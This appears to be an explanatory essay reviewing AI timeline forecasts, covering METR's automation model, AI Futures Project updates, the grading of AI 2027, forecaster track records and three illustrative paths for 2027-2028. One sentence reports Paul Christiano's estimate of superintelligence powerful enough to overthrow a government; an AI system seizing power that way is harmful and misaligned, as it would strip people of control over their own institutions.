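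Kwa's date comes from a calculation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa assumes that AI did between a quarter and half of the work in AI research in January 2026, and that its share rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. As a rough version, suppose AI did half the work in January 2026 and a 17-fold increase in effective compute would raise its share to 73%, an assumption near the middle of Kwa's range. Going from 50% to 99% would then take 4.6 increases of that size. If methods improve fivefold a year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, each increase takes about 13 months, so AI would reach 99% in early 2031. Kwa's full model gives 2032 because it starts from a lower share and slows the growth of chips and staff after 2029, though it also counts AI's help with research.

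The model's inputs are educated guesses, and Kwa spent about 15 hours on the exercise. Kwa also doubts that anyone could test the model on earlier years, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. But changing the guesses moves the date surprisingly little. It falls after 2036 only if research gets harder quickly and better AI capabilities are slow to produce more automation.

Kokotajlo belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) relies most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo puts this factor at 2 today and thinks it would be about 20 for an AI able to replace the programmers. The gain over working without AI, which is the factor minus 1, therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until May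 2028.

Today's uplift is uncertain because programmers misjudge how much AI helps them. If it were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers possible, the same calculation would give a date of spring 2030. So even a 25-fold overestimate of today's gain would put the date less than two years too early. The date depends much more on the assumption that the gain will keep doubling.

The group also extrapolated company revenue and METR's time horizon, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same person chose the inputs for each. A co-author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its estimated chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The group's dates all assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

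### When could growth run away?

AI could reach every milestone in the table without a singularity. Kwa's model excludes one by design, because AI takes over a growing share of the research but never all of it, and progress speeds up without limit only if the supply of chips and people does too. Yet in most of the model's simulations, software becomes at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035.

Runaway growth is a separate question, and fewer people make forecasts about it. In November, Kokotajlo and Erdil debated the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, a difference both agreed was not huge. Erdil's 20% is consistent with a median of 2040 for full automation if Erdil expects either an explosion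 fairly soon or a long wait.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of models on human preferences, estimates a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Others care most about the delay between automating AI research and building AI that beats top experts at everything. Greenblatt's median for this delay is about 1.75 years if AI research reaches parity before 2035. Subtracting the two median dates gives a misleading 3.5 years, because each step has a small chance of taking very long, and those chances add up and push the later median back.

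In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected a delay of about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, while Eli Lifland, another member of the group, expected about two. The August update lowered the probability of very short delays, because the earlier forecasting model had left out the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it benefits from a better method.

### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

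The AI Futures Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with others in April 2025. In it, a fictional company automates its coding and then builds superintelligence, all in 2027. Lifland said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, the scenario was better described as the single most likely course of events. Its dates are earlier than the median because progress can fall behind this schedule by much more than it can get ahead of it.

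The group has since revised its forecast twice. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. By spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Swings of a year or more within a few months suggest the dates depend heavily on the latest models.

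The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. The group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was also lower than the scenario's, mainly because the group had since decided that the speed-up had been smaller from the start.

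The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, where the scenario did well, so counting every prediction equally raises the average to 75%. At that pace, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take 16. By August the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

Outside graders reached similar conclusions. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and 4 as behind. The rest were still emerging or not yet testable. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded a 2024 essay that also forecast AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track, four were unsettled, and one, that freely available models would fade, was clearly wrong.

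These grades don't cover the intelligence explosion that made *AI 2027* famous, which was not due until 2027. The scenario has earned credit for forecasting the pace of progress, but its feedback loop is untested because steady and runaway growth look much alike before the explosion.

AI companies have made bolder forecasts with less detail. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. That date is now close. Claude's proofs would meet that standard in mathematics, but METR doubts that even Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so the forecast will probably be wrong about "most disciplines".

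### Two forecasters who changed their minds

Cotra is a strong forecaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists her third among 421 people who predicted the year's results. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised her estimate to allow for a possible acceleration.

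Within weeks of Cotra's January forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66). With ten months of the forecast period left, Cotra concluded in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that her forecast was much too low. Her new guess, in March, was more than 100 hours. METR's November results point to about 40 hours. That is at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, so she may have overcorrected, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

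In August 2025 Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, because that year's models had not brought a very large jump. Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double about every 170 days. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to a working week in July 2027, about eight months later than it did. By spring 2026 Greenblatt had raised the estimate to about 26%.

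Greenblatt had expected agents to handle software tasks about four times as long as METR's time horizon when the results could be checked easily and with few resources and the work needed few new ideas. The true figure seemed to be about 20 times. He argues that such checks help in two ways. Developers can train the model on these tasks, and the agent can write tests, run them and keep fixing its work until it passes. When only the developer has the answer, the model can still be trained on the task, but the agent can't check its own work in this way.

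### What did larger groups get wrong?

The table shows the median forecasts that the 421 people in the Epoch survey made for the end of 2025. Most of them found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a typical group.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
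| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters did well on benchmarks, with one large underestimate and one modest overestimate. Their revenue forecasts were the least accurate, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so accurately forecasting next year's benchmarks is weak evidence that someone is right about the next decade.

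Groups with less of a stake in rapid progress made less accurate forecasts. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, including those of LEAP, a panel made up of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of forecasting world events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The best model had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and the top score was 94% by September 2026.

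Todd's early forecasts underestimated progress, largely because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. This was a reasonable mistake, and the same approach would overestimate progress if it slowed.

AI company leaders were the main group to predict faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

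Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved two such problems in the second half of 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Older surveys put general milestones even further away. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* cites one in which AI experts gave a 50% chance of automating all human jobs by 2116, and another in which superforecasters gave the same chance of AGI by 2081. Neither date has arrived, and automating all jobs would include physical work such as plumbing and nursing. But forecasters who were 28 years off on mathematics deserve less trust on other milestones. Predictions of short timelines also call for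 caution. According to the same comment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and 20 months later he gave the same estimate.

Forecasts of real-world effects have a more mixed record. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, projecting $38 billion for the largest company in September, compared with about $65 billion for Anthropic. People also used AI at work somewhat more than forecasters expected, for 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025 instead of 4%.

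Forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark progress and revenue, but their forecasts of social change beyond spending and use were either right or too high. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. The Epoch group expected public concern to rise about three times as high as it did.

### Three paths for 2027 and 2028

The next table extends METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from November 2026, when they stood at roughly 40 hours and 174 points. In the slowdown row, both return to their pace from before the 2024 acceleration. In the steady row, the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year. In the runaway row, progress is twice as fast as in the steady row in the first year and four times as fast in the second. These rates are illustrative and are not anyone's published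 forecast.

| Path | Horizon, November 2027 | Horizon, November 2028 | ECI, November 2027 | ECI, November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 130 hours | 430 hours | 180 | 186 |
| Steady growth | 400 hours | 4,100 hours | 188 | 202 |
| Runaway growth | 4,100 hours | Too long to measure | 202 | 258 |

In a **slowdown**, agents would handle projects of about three working weeks in late 2027 and eleven weeks a year later. AI research would still need people well into the 2030s. Few of the forecasters above treat this as the most likely course for the next two years, although the commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Kwa describes how progress could stall: the numbers of chips and staff grow more slowly from about 2030, nobody finds a better design for models, and companies run out of useful new ways to use computing power.

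Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, also thinks a slowdown is more likely after 2030, when AI will already use a large share of the world's chips. Governments or companies could deliberately cause one sooner. Kokotajlo and Christiano both exclude deliberate slowing from their forecasts, so this wouldn't show that either had been wrong.

**Steady growth.** On this path, agents would complete well-specified projects of two working years by late 2028. Legg's and Hassabis's milestones could arrive on schedule without an explosion. Wiblin thinks AI research could plausibly be fully automated in 2028 if current trends merely continue, but he sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. Erdil puts the chance of no explosion before 2029 at about 80%. He also makes two easily checked predictions for 2027: that AI will be able to beat any video game on the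 Steam store, and that it will control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's capabilities to grow quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly. Even if AI designs drugs faster, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials unless regulators find quicker ways to test the drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

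Kapoor and colleagues give no dates. Their view implies that in 2027 and 2028 AI systems will keep setting benchmark records, the "growing chasm" between benchmark performance and open-ended work will persist, and most professions will change only gradually. They take the possibility of AI-driven AI research seriously and have begun testing for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. If reviewers accepted such papers in 2027, that would be a sign that the gap is closing.

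**Runaway growth.** Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which is faster than the August update implied. Christiano gives it a one-in-three chance within a year, and Erdil's 20% estimate also falls under this scenario. Mild runaway growth would be hard to recognise at first, because METR's measurements are not precise enough to distinguish a slightly shrinking doubling time from a constant one. The strong version in the table would be obvious, because two years' worth of steady growth would happen in one.

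Signs of acceleration should appear inside AI companies before they appear in public benchmarks. In Kokotajlo's forecast, a leading company would value its coding AI more than all its human programmers by about early 2028, and each new generation of models would arrive faster than extra chips could explain. If companies still depend on their programmers at the end of 2028, his forecast will have been wrong, but Kwa's and Greenblatt's could still prove right.
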